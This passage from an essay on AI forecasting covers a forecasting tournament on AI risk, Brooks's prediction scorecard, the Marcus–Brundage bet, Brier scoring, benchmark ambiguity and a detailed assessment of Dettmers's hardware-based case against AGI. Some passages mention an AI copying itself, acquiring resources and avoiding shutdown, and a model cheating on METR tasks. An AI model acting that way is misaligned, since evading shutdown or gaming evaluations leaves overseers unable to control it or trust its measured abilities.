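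By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Six of the concerned participants had lowered their forecasts, but three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public were responding more to AI risk. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The answer was expected to narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that any one near-term question could explain about 5% to 10% of the disagreement.

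Both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of their disagreement. They also largely agreed on feasibility. The median sceptic thought there was a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant thought there was an 88% chance. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

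Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Someone who gives an event a 0.1% chance can expect at most a 10% chance of later raising that to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. The sceptics therefore couldn't expect to move far, whatever the question. The 70 years between 2030 and 2100 also leave time for either outcome. The participants may have missed better questions, and nobody asked what they would believe if several surprising things happened together. Ten answers might explain much more than one, or hardly any more if they all reflected the same trend.

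An earlier tournament had a similar result. Specialists and superforecasters discussed existential risks for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and neither side materially changed the other's views (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). In other fields, opponents who work together report mixed results. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars surveyed said someone had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and about 41% said it was complicated.

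People who disagree about AI in 2100 should therefore not expect test results in 2028 to bring them together. They can use near-term tests to settle near-term claims and remain very uncertain about the rest. Tests should help more in a dispute about 2030, because two years cover much of the period in question, though the study didn't measure this. The study was also small, its participants were chosen because they disagreed strongly, and it was about risk, which depends on what people do with AI as well as whether they can build it.

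### Two public records

On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Each is labelled with one or more of "no earlier than" a given year, "by" a given year, and "not in my lifetime", which he takes to mean not before 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that the predictions had held up pretty well, though he had been a little too optimistic overall. Later that year, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he scored seven more before their dates had passed, leaving 19 open, none dated before 2030.

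For example, he had predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027. In 2025 their share was less than 8.5%. But he had also expected suborbital tourist flights more than once a week by 2026, and neither of the two companies in the business will fly that often.

This is a much better record than most commentators on AI can show, but Brooks scores his own predictions and didn't give probabilities for them. Many of them say only that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain date, and a forecaster can get those right by being far too pessimistic. "Not before 2028" is correct whether the event happens in 2028 or in 2128. He took more of a risk when he gave both an earliest and a latest date. He expected a major city to ban human drivers from part of its area no earlier than 2027 and by 2031, and he now thinks there is a serious risk that it won't happen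 by 2031.

The meaning of "driverless" has also shifted. In 2018 Brooks predicted that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. He meant cars that needed no human help, but he now counts Waymo's cars, which can call on remote staff when they get stuck. This makes his prediction easier to refute, and he still scores it as correct. Waymo served five major cities in 2025 and aimed for ten in 2026, so it would then have to expand fivefold in 2027 to reach 50. For other predictions, he uses a category called "hemming and hawing" for things that seem to have happened but rely on people behind the scenes, and he counts his predictions about them as accurate. He also predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major American city would let riders choose any pick-up and drop-off point before 2032. By the looser definition, Waymo may already have proved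 that wrong. There can be good reasons to change a definition, but the new one should then apply to every prediction that uses the word.

Some of his newer predictions are harder to check. For example, he predicts that robots' "deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036", but two people could watch the same robot and disagree about whether its dexterity is pathetic.

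*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out a bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. If AI systems can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If they can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. A panel will judge the results. Three of the tasks are to write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, and make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. Brundage can miss only two tasks, so he needs the panel to accept at least one of these three.

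At these odds, Brundage comes out ahead on average only if his chance of winning is above 20,000/22,000, or about 91%. Marcus could believe that AI had an 85% chance of passing and still be right to take the bet, so his winning would not show that progress had been slow. On Metaculus, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance in an early forecast for *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. The deadline is more than a year away.

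### Scoring forecasts

The usual way to score a probability forecast is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Forecasters get the best expected Brier score by stating the probability they believe. The score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if it happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. Suppose an engineer thinks that something is 60% likely. If they say 60%, their expected score is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. If they say 90% to sound more authoritative, it is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 they would get by always saying 50%. Exaggerating improves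 their score by 0.15 if the event happens but worsens it by 0.45 if it doesn't, because a failed 90% forecast scores more than twice as high as a failed 60% one.

Average scores mean little without enough resolved forecasts, and most people in disputes about AI have only a handful or none. The Marcus–Brundage bet will add one result to each man's record, and none of Irpan's dates for AGI has arrived. Dettmers has published dated predictions, but it will take years for enough of them to resolve.

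A listener may not learn much even from ten results. Suppose an engineer makes ten independent forecasts at 90% and eight come true. Someone whose 90% forecasts come true 90% of the time has a 19% chance of getting exactly eight right. An overconfident person whose 90% forecasts come true only 70% of the time has a 23% chance. The likelihood ratio is 1.2, so the record hardly distinguishes them. Real records contain even less information, because the forecasts are seldom independent. For example, several of Brooks's predictions depend on how well a few companies do with driverless taxis.

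Scores also depend on how hard the questions were. A forecaster who gives 99% to ten near-certainties will have an excellent average score, so it is best to compare forecasters on the same questions.

### How tests break

A prediction can name a benchmark, a score and a date and still be ambiguous if it doesn't specify how the benchmark will be run. ARC-AGI-3 tests AI models on unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. When it came out in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. On 3 September, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. The prediction "An AI will score 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026" had come true with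 the second harness but not with the standard one.

The standard harness gives a fair comparison between models. The higher score may be more relevant to a claim about whether anyone can build a system that does something, because the harness is part of the system. The people making the claim have to say which score they mean.

METR's time horizons depend on what counts as success. In June 2026 it estimated the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol at 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated. METR did not consider the figures robust. A bet on whether any model would reach 40 hours that summer could have been judged won or lost depending on the scoring rule, even though it named a quantity, a threshold, a date and a respected source.

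A benchmark can also lose its value before the claim is settled. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped treating SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 software problems, as a good measure of coding ability. It had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%) had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model could therefore solve all 500 problems and still score below 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which could inflate their scores. Whether a prediction of a 90% score came true would therefore have depended partly on the benchmark's errors.

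The rule for wording a test is to decide in advance everything that the people running it could otherwise decide after seeing the results, if it could turn a yes into a no. For an AI benchmark, the wording should therefore name:

- the version of the benchmark and the harness;
- who runs it, and how much time and compute the model may use;
- how cheating, crashes and faulty problems count;
- which later corrections count, and what replaces the benchmark if its publisher withdraws it.

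Under this rule, the engineer's claim about training runs also needs to specify which estimates to use. If Epoch AI revises its estimate for 2026 after the bet begins, the increase could be less than fourfold measured from the old figure but more than fourfold measured from the new one. The 2026 figure and the later figure compared with it should both come from the estimates published on 30 June 2029.

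## A worked case: a GPU specialist's argument that AGI will not happen

On 10 December 2025 Dettmers published the essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. Within a week Dan Fu answered it with *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. Both men make AI models run faster on the same kinds of chip, but they disagree about how much faster the models can still get and what follows from that. Most of their claims concern hardware that other people can measure, so readers can check a good part of the dispute without trusting either of them.

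### What Dettmers knows and what he claims

Dettmers specialises in quantisation, which means storing a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) in fewer bits, so that they take up less memory and reach the processor sooner. In *My Journey Towards Coding Agents*, Dettmers (2026) recounts that one of his methods, QLoRA, became a staple of the industry and that hardware makers built findings from his research into Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. He left the field in August 2024, partly because he thought research on efficiency was reaching diminishing returns. Leaving meant that he published nothing for about a year and that prospective students lost interest in working with him. His decision to leave is good evidence that he sincerely believes returns are diminishing, but not that he is right.

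Dettmers's essay starts from the point that computation is physical. A chip takes longer to fetch data that is farther away. Processors keep data in caches of different sizes, and the larger ones are slower even though they use the same technology. As transistors shrink, arithmetic becomes more efficient much faster than fetching data does. Dettmers says memory now takes up almost all of a chip's area.

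He then argues that linear progress in any field needs exponential resources, because ideas in a mature field overlap and each refinement adds less. Better GPUs used to supply those resources. He thinks their performance per cost peaked around 2018, and that later gains came from features designers can add only once, such as tensor cores and 8-bit and then 4-bit arithmetic. He expects the gains from making racks of GPUs work together better to run out too, "maybe 2026, maybe 2027", and thinks scaling has one or two years left. Finally, he says AGI must be able to do physical work, which robots will not learn to do cheaply because data from the physical world cost too much to collect.

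| Claim | Within his speciality? | Date given | What the argument leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving data limits computation | Yes | None | How far software can reduce the movement |
| Linear progress needs exponential resources | Only as it applies to chips and models | None | A scale for progress, and how much more of it AGI needs |
| GPU performance per cost has peaked | Yes | About 2018 | Which kind of arithmetic, and whose cost |
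| Rack-level gains will run out | Mostly | 2026 or 2027 | What to measure |
| One or two years of scaling remain | Partly, since it also depends on money and power | End of 2026 to end of 2027 | The size of the largest possible training run |
| AGI must include physical work | No | None | Why AI that did all other work would not count |

To his credit, the claims he dates are mostly the ones closest to his own work, but he gives almost no other numbers. He also goes well outside his field, as when he argues that the human brain has reached a physical limit because a pregnant woman could not feed two bigger brains. Even if this is true, it sets no limit on a data centre, which can draw a billion watts from the grid, while a brain uses about 20.

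### How much of a GPU goes unused

Fu leads the team that writes kernels at Together AI, a company that runs AI models for customers. Kernels are the small programs that carry out a model's operations on a GPU. According to Together AI's summary of his reply, recent training runs such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 used only about 20% of their chips' peak speed. During inference, when models answer users, the figure is often below 10%. The company says designing software and hardware together will bring "the next order of magnitude in performance".

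However, Baobao Algorithm Notes calculates a utilisation of about 37% for DeepSeek-V3 in *How Efficient Is DeepSeek V3?* The two figures are compatible because a chip's peak speed depends on the precision used. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.66 million chip-hours. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so the run needed about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, and each chip averaged 343 trillion per second. The chip's peak is about 989 trillion per second at 16 bits and 1,979 trillion at 8 bits, so utilisation was 35% of the 16-bit peak or 17% of the 8-bit peak. Meta reported 390 trillion per second for Llama 4 on similar chips, which is 39% or 20%.

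Both developers trained largely in 8-bit arithmetic, so Fu can fairly use the lower figures. But some steps need more than 8 bits of precision, so no developer could run at peak 8-bit speed throughout training.

Raising utilisation from 20% to 40% would double the useful training computation from the same chips, and raising it to 100%, which nobody achieves, would multiply it by five. When the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, a doubling equals six months of growth and a factor of five equals 14 months. Training in 4-bit arithmetic, which Fu also proposes, could double peak throughput again on Blackwell chips. Combined, the two changes give at most a factor of ten, so Together AI's "order of magnitude" would require perfect utilisation and a complete switch to 4 bits. These are also one-off gains of the kind Dettmers describes, so they would postpone a limit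 on training by a year or so without removing it.

Much of the shortfall in inference comes from the bottleneck that Dettmers describes, though inference seems to leave more room for improvement because utilisation could in principle rise from 5% to 100%. Nvidia's B200 can do about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second and fetch 8 trillion bytes per second from memory, or about 560 operations for each byte. To write one token, a model uses each weight for one multiplication and one addition. If each weight takes up one byte and the chip is serving one user, the chip does two operations per byte, and its utilisation is under 0.4%. Serving 20 users with each pass over the weights raises that to about 7%. Each user's conversation also adds stored data that the chip has to fetch separately.

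Fu's low figure for inference is therefore evidence for Dettmers's first claim as well as for Fu's own. They disagree about how much software can help. Fu has a strong record in this area. He co-created FlashAttention, an algorithm that speeds up transformers by reorganising how GPUs access memory, according to AI Engineer's *Dan Fu*. Together AI also describes a customer whose voice assistant needed its first 64 tokens in about 100 milliseconds and was getting them in 281. Fu's team cut this to 77 with a single kernel that ran the whole model. That is 3.6 times as fast on the same type of chip, but the team had also helped the customer choose a new model architecture, so the software can't be credited with the whole gain. The kernel was designed to approach the limit set by memory bandwidth. Once it reaches that limit, further gains have to come from moving less data or from faster memory.

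Claims of much larger gains depend on changing more than the software. In Sequoia Capital's *Why Hardware-Software Co-Design Is AI’s Real 100x*, the chip analyst Dylan Patel argues that small gains in the model, the kernels and the chip multiply to a factor of 100. A hundredfold gain is between six and seven doublings. Raising training utilisation from 20% to its ceiling provides little more than two, so the rest would have to come from new models and new chips.

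Fu also argues that models lag behind the hardware. Developers trained the models of 2025 on older chips, and clusters of 100,000 or more of the newest GPUs had hardly begun to produce results. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, for example, both came from the generation of chips before Blackwell. Nesov adds in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* that the first new chips to arrive are too few to serve a large flagship model to all its users, so a laboratory may train such a model on them and wait to release it until more chips are ready. If so, a disappointing model in late 2025 is weak evidence of what the chips of that time can do.

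### Whether GPUs have stopped improving

Dettmers's claim that performance per cost peaked around 2018 is the easiest to check. The table compares the 2018 version of Nvidia's V100 with its B200, announced in 2024. The speeds and power ratings (300 and 1,000 watts) come from Nvidia's specifications. Nvidia does not publish list prices, so the last column is based on assumed prices of $10,000 for the V100, roughly what buyers paid, and $35,000 for the B200, the middle of the range Jensen Huang gave in 2024.

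| | V100 | B200 | Gain | Gain per watt | Gain per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit arithmetic, trillion operations per second | 15.7 | 75 | 4.8× | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| 16-bit arithmetic in tensor cores | 125 | 2,250 | 18× | 5.4× | 5.1× |
| Lowest precision in tensor cores (16-bit, then 4-bit) | 125 | 9,000 | 72× | 22× | 21× |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 0.9 | 8 | 8.9× | 2.7× | 2.5× |

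For 32-bit arithmetic, Dettmers is nearly right. A gain of 1.4 times in six years is about 5% a year. But developers do little of their AI training in 32-bit arithmetic. The second row, where performance per dollar rose about fivefold, or about 31% a year, is a fairer test. Three of the features on his list (16-bit precision, tensor cores and high-bandwidth memory) can't explain that gain, because the V100 already had them. In 2024 Epoch AI put the trend for AI chips at about 30% a year. Including the gains from lower precision, the improvement is about 21-fold. Dettmers is right that most of the extra factor of four can't be repeated, because there are few bits left to remove.

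The price of a chip is also a poor guide to what it costs to make, because a manufacturer with more orders than it can fill may keep much of an improvement as profit. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a 2026 interview, Patel discusses why an H100 is worth more than it was three years earlier, even though faster chips are on the market. A shortage would explain the increase, and so would better models that make each hour of computing more valuable. Neither explanation means that chips have stopped improving.

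Dettmers also says in the essay that the last generation of significant GPU improvements has essentially arrived. Evidence against this comes from Nvidia's next chip, Rubin, which Nvidia lists with a memory bandwidth of 22 terabytes per second. That is 2.75 times the B200's, and bandwidth is what Dettmers considers scarce. He did allow for better memory technology, so he could call this an exception, but it is a large one. Its effect on performance per dollar depends on what Nvidia charges.

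Some of Dettmers's later work bears on his claim about precision. In December 2025 he wrote that any further change of data type would only trade memory against computing efficiency. Dettmers (2026), in *dlab Open Source Week*, reports that his laboratory now gets high-quality output from a model with 35 billion parameters at 1.5 bits per weight, running at 450 tokens per second on a Mac. The model has 2.7 times less data to store and move than it would at 4 bits. This is still the kind of trade he described, since the chip must convert the weights to a format it can calculate with, but it can be well worth making when memory is the bottleneck. The result is self-reported, and "high-quality" is not a score that others can check.

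An AI agent did the optimising for that result without supervision. Dettmers had written in the essay that even a superintelligence could not improve the software for running models by much. He doesn't give the speed before the agent started, so readers can't tell how much the agent contributed.

### How many years of scaling remain

Dettmers believes in scaling laws. He argues that better GPUs used to offset the exponential cost of scaling, so developers paid roughly linear costs for linear gains, and that they now have to pay the full exponential cost.

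The figures don't support that account of the past. If training compute grows fourfold a year and chips offer 1.3 times as much compute per dollar each year, spending has to grow about 3.1-fold a year. Costs were already growing exponentially, and better chips offset only a small part of that growth. If chips stopped improving, spending would have to grow fourfold a year instead. If developers could afford to spend at most 100 times as much on a single run as they do now, they would reach that limit in 4.1 years with improving chips and 3.3 years without. So even if Dettmers is completely right about GPUs, scaling would end less than a year sooner.

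His claim that costs are now exponential fits what companies are spending. Patel's interviewer cites a forecast of $600 billion in capital spending by Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft in 2026. Tom's Hardware later put their plans at about $725 billion, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025. At that rate, they would spend about $7 trillion in 2030, nearly a quarter of what the American economy produced in 2025. Growth has to slow well before then unless AI earns extraordinary sums.

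Not all of that money goes on chips, and even less goes on training, but it allows a rough check on whether chips are still improving. Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year. If spending on chips rose by 77% a year, each dollar bought about 1.4 times as much computing power as a year earlier. The two figures cover different buyers and periods, so this is only a plausibility check, but it agrees with the table and not with a peak in 2018.

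Capital spending also takes years to have its full effect. The interviewer calculates that $600 billion would rent close to 50 gigawatts of computing for a year, far more than anyone could connect in 2026, and infers that much of the money is for later years. This supports Fu's point about lag. It also makes Dettmers's deadline demanding, because companies will still be switching on equipment they have already paid for when his two years run out.

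He calls further scaling after that "physically infeasible". This is a stronger claim than "too expensive", and he would need to support it with a figure for the largest training run that physics allows. Epoch AI's estimates of the limits on scaling through 2030 are consistent with power or chip constraints causing a slowdown before then, but they don't show a physical barrier in 2027.

### Whether progress has levelled off

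Shortly before the essay, Dettmers had suggested that Google's Gemini might signal a plateau, after which models would no longer improve meaningfully. The Epoch Capabilities Index is a good test of this because it combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model, so the score can keep rising after any one benchmark is saturated. The highest score was 153.4 in November 2025 and 167 in September 2026. That is a rise of about 17 points a year, compared with 14 to 15 over the preceding period.

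That is strong evidence against a plateau in the first ten months. It is weak evidence that progress sped up, because a record two points lower would have put the rate back at about 15 points a year. It also doesn't show where the gains came from, since larger training runs, new chips, better algorithms and more computing at the time of answering could all raise the index. Dettmers could therefore be right about GPUs even if he is wrong about the plateau. He could also still be right about a plateau, because his window for scaling runs to the end of 2027. If the record rose by less than seven points during 2027, about half the earlier rate, it would be fair to say that he had predicted one.

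Dettmers's claim that linear progress needs exponential resources depends on how progress is measured, and he doesn't choose a scale. On the index, progress has been roughly linear while the compute used in the largest training runs has grown exponentially, as he says. But METR's time horizons have grown exponentially too. He also doesn't say how many more steps AGI would take. Exponential growth in resources would be a nuisance if AGI needed ten more doublings, but would make it impossible if it needed a hundred.

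### From slower GPUs to no AGI

Suppose Dettmers is right about everything to do with hardware, and GPUs, racks and training runs all stop improving at the end of 2027. To conclude that AGI will not happen, he still has to rule out every route to it that doesn't rely on bigger training runs on better GPUs.

The most obvious of these is better software. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, as Epoch AI's data suggest they have recently, five years of progress would make the same hardware about 240 times as effective. That is nearly as much as four years of fourfold annual growth in compute would add. This may be too optimistic, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and nobody knows how quickly they would find them if compute stopped growing. But Dettmers needs a reason to think they would find almost nothing. He argues that the transformer is close to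 physically optimal, but doesn't estimate how close.

Elsewhere in the essay, Dettmers praises two small Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, for approaching the best models with far fewer resources, and warns that advances in software could make the large laboratories' data centres a liability. He means this as a criticism of those laboratories, but if he is right, clever research can replace a great deal of hardware, and a limit on hardware matters less for AGI.

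Dettmers also leaves out other kinds of hardware. A reader asked why he had not mentioned memristors, components that can store a number and calculate with it in the same place. Brower (2025) agreed in a comment on *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, although he thinks that AGI will happen and that researchers first have to work out how the brain organises its memory. Nobody has shown that memristors can run large models at scale. But they are designed to reduce the time and energy spent moving data, so anyone who claims AGI will never happen has to address them.

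Dettmers's argument about physical work seems inconsistent. He says that AGI must include physical work because it is the largest sector of the economy. He then plays down robots because, he says, factories are already automated and most of the unsolved problems, such as stitching sleeves to a T-shirt, are not worth solving. But if physical work is the largest sector and machines already do the profitable part of factory work, the rest must include a lot of valuable work that people still do by hand. The reader who raised memristors gave the example of caring for old people and people with dementia. At most, Dettmers shows that robots may be unprofitable in some jobs.

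His definition settles much of the dispute. The discussion of robots matters only if AGI has to do physical work. In that case, progress on language models is not enough, and the cost of robot data becomes a serious bottleneck. Fu's title says only that AGI *can* happen, although the notes for their later conversation quote it as "will". Dettmers says it *will not*. Both could be right if AGI is possible but nobody ever finds it worth paying for.

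### His earlier forecasts

Dettmers had made a similar argument twice before. In a 2015 essay whose title ends *Why the Singularity Is Nowhere Near*, he estimated that running the algorithms of a human brain would take at least 10^21 FLOP per second and concluded that a technological singularity was unlikely this century.

A critic on LessWrong in 2021 agreed that the essay was worth reading but disputed its arithmetic. Dettmers had multiplied the number of synapses by the number of branches on each neuron, as if every synapse needed a separate calculation with every branch. The critic thought a simulation could add up the effects branch by branch, so he replaced the product with something closer to a sum. He also dropped a factor of 25 that Dettmers had included for keeping track of recent events in the cell. These and similar changes lowered the figure by a factor of about 50,000, though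 the critic warned readers not to treat the result as his own estimate.

One commenter wrote that the healthy response was to call Dettmers "overconfident" rather than wrong, since he had given a single very high figure, while a forecasting site's median was about 6 × 10^17 and its range covered several orders of magnitude. Another found a more basic fault in the argument. The computation needed to simulate a brain is enough for human-level intelligence, but another design might need less, and a case for impossibility has to establish the minimum. A third suggested that the analysis would be much more reasonable if "AGI" were replaced by "whole brain emulation", which is one route to AGI.

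Hardware has since reached that number. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second at 16 bits, so the chips that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s, have a combined peak of about 2 × 10^21. Those chips are spread across many places, and a million H100s with their cooling would draw about 1.7 gigawatts, 85 million times as much as a brain. Dettmers was right that silicon would be far less efficient than a brain, but he was wrong to treat that as a barrier to reaching the total.

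Around 2020 he went further, writing in comments on the same forum, as tim_dettmers, that AGI would be physically impossible on classical computers. He said chips would reach the limits set by atoms, heat and the speed of light "within a couple of years", and after that models would not improve much. He thought "two orders of magnitude of additional capability" were realistic, and saw quantum computers in about 2035 to 2037 as the only real possibility.

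The part of his forecast with a date has failed. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, could not do useful software work on its own, while by March 2026 METR put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon at almost 12 hours. Whether this is an improvement of more than two orders of magnitude depends on how he measured "capability". He also used a different definition of AGI then, which required a system not to make "silly" mistakes. He added that if such mistakes were allowed, his forecast would be much the same as that of a colleague who expected AGI far sooner.

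In 2020 he put the limit a couple of years away, and in 2025 he put it one or two years away. One failed forecast is a short track record, and the limit may be real this time. But the failure is a reason to rely less on his dates, especially where they assume that nobody will find a way around a known obstacle, though it is no reason to doubt his explanation of why caches are slow.

### What each man has at stake

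Both Dettmers and Fu have reasons to hope they are right. Dettmers runs a university laboratory that builds free tools for running large models on a desktop machine or a laptop. He says students are pessimistic because they assume the future of research belongs to whoever has the most GPUs, and he argues that universities will do the most exciting work of the next decade because their resources are limited. His prediction is easier to believe if scaling is about to end. Fu says there are still efficiency gains to be found, and his employer sells such gains.

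These interests are a reason to look for omissions, and both sides left out something that would have helped the other. Dettmers doesn't mention that GPUs in use reach only a small fraction of their peak speed. Together AI's summary of Fu's reply doesn't mention that utilisation has a ceiling, or that low utilisation in inference is largely a memory problem.

When Dettmers and Fu met on The MAD Podcast in January 2026, they agreed about much of what matters in practice. Both thought AI's impact would come from useful products spreading through the economy, and both were already enthusiastic about AI agents. Fu thought agents had crossed a threshold even in writing GPU kernels, which he considers the hardest test, and compared managing them to managing interns. Dettmers told listeners to use agents or be left behind. He objects to the idea of AGI and to what he sees as an American bet that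 whoever builds superintelligence will win everything, but he does not think AI is overrated, though his essay's title might suggest that he does.

### The verdicts

The table uses evidence available in late 2026. "Open" means the claim could still turn out to be true or false, and "untestable as stated" means the claim needs a measure or definition before anyone can check it.

| Claim | Verdict | Main reason |
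|---|---|---|
| Dettmers: moving data limits computation | Supported | Memory bandwidth has grown about half as fast as arithmetic in doublings, and inference leaves most of a chip's arithmetic idle |
| Dettmers: linear progress needs exponential resources | Untestable as stated | Progress is linear on one scale and exponential on another |
| Dettmers: GPU performance per cost peaked around 2018 | Contradicted | It has risen about fivefold at 16 bits, though only 1.4-fold at 32 bits |
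| Dettmers: gains from lower precision are at an end | Open | Few bits remain to remove, but his own laboratory reports good output at 1.5 bits per weight |
| Dettmers: rack-level gains run out in 2026 or 2027 | Untestable as stated | He names no quantity that would stop rising |
| Dettmers: one or two years of scaling remain | Open | The window closes at the end of 2027 |
| Dettmers: AI progress may have reached a plateau | Contradicted so far | The Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 153.4 to 167 in ten months |
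| Dettmers: AGI must include physical work | Untestable as stated | It is a choice of definition |
| Dettmers: AGI will not happen | Open | His argument leaves out better software and other kinds of chip |
| Fu: training uses about 20% of peak speed | Supported | True of two large runs measured against the 8-bit peak |
| Fu: models lag behind the newest hardware | Supported for late 2025 | His examples trained on the generation before Blackwell |
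| Together AI, on Fu's behalf: a tenfold gain is available | Open | In training it would take perfect utilisation and 4-bit arithmetic throughout |
| Fu: AGI can happen | Open | Unused capacity shows room for growth, not how much growth AGI needs |
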